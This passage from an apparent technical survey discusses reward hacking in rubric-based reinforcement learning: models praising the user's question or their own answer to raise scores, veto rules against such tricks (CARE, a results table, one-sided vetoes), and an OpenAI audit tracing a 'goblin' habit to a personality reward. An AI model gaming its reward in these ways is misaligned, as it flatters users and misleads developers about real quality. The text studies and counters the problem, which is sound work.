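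Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, looked through early training runs for texts with suspiciously high scores and classified the tricks they found. The two that stood out were opening with praise for the user's question and praising the answer itself, for example as well structured and comprehensive. In later runs, any text that did either scored zero. Huang and colleagues report that this rule prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer, but they give no figures for a run without it.

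At each training step, CARE has a judging model compare the highest-scoring text for a prompt with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the text has exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a rule against the trick. The score is the share of criteria met, or 0 if the text breaks any added rule. For example, a text that meets nine criteria and breaks one added rule scores 0, whereas averaging all ten would give it 0.9.

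The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters. Arena-Hard 2.0 tests open-ended answers, and InfoBench tests detailed instructions.

| Training | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed criteria | 2.0 | 81.2 |
| Added rules, averaged with the rest | 3.4 | 80.8 |
| Added rules as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 |
| Added rules as vetoes, no reference answer | 4.4 | 77.4 |

The veto beat averaging on both tests, which supports the view that averaging lets a model compensate for a trick with good marks elsewhere. But a veto magnifies the effect of a mistaken rule. Human checkers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about exploitation when there was a reference answer to compare against, and with 67.1% when there wasn't. Without a reference answer, the model also did worse on InfoBench than it did with no added rules.

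Fixed vetoes may also become less effective as training continues. When Li and colleagues trained with two general rules against exploitation, the share of wins against the reference answers began to fall after about 220 steps. With the complete CARE method, which also makes vague criteria more precise, results were still improving at 300 steps. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries a remedy that takes less work, leaving the rubric unchanged but using a random selection of its criteria for scoring at each step.

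As described earlier, multiplying by zero raises negative scores, so −0.4 would become 0. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) avoids this with a one-sided veto. If a checker detects an exploit, a positive preference score becomes 0 and a negative one stays as it is. The veto gives no bonus for avoiding the exploit, so the model has no new reward to optimize. However, an image with the exploit that would have scored 1.5 still gets 0, which ranks it above a weak image without the exploit that scores −0.4.

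### The "goblin" audit

Penalties and vetoes counteract a faulty reward without removing it. When OpenAI investigated why its models used goblins in metaphors, it looked for the reward responsible. Once GPT-5.1 was out, ChatGPT wrote "goblin" 2.75 times as often as before, but no evaluation score had dropped to reveal the change.

The first clue was that the word occurred mostly in replies written in the optional "Nerdy" personality. These replies were 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per reply as the rest of ChatGPT.

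The researchers then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher. Developers can run this test on any word whose frequency is rising, without a theory of why a reward might favor it.

The comparison can't separate the word's effect on the score from the effect of style, because an output that mentions a goblin may also be more playful, which this reward was meant to encourage. A stricter test would change only the word and score both versions. The 76.2% figure doesn't show how large the advantage was, although GRPO can turn even a small one into strong pressure.

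OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but use of the words rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI also trained later models on some of the model's outputs, which reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality and still used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered training data that contained the creature words. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI added an instruction against the words to its coding tool, Codex, as a stopgap.

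Blocking "goblin" during generation, as Antislop can, would have removed the word but left in place the reward that favored creature metaphors. The search of GPT-5.5's training data also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which the model could have used instead. A longer list of banned words would also have blocked legitimate uses, including most mentions of frogs.

But removing the reward would not have been enough either, because the data for later models already contained the words. Filtering that data by word was part of the solution.
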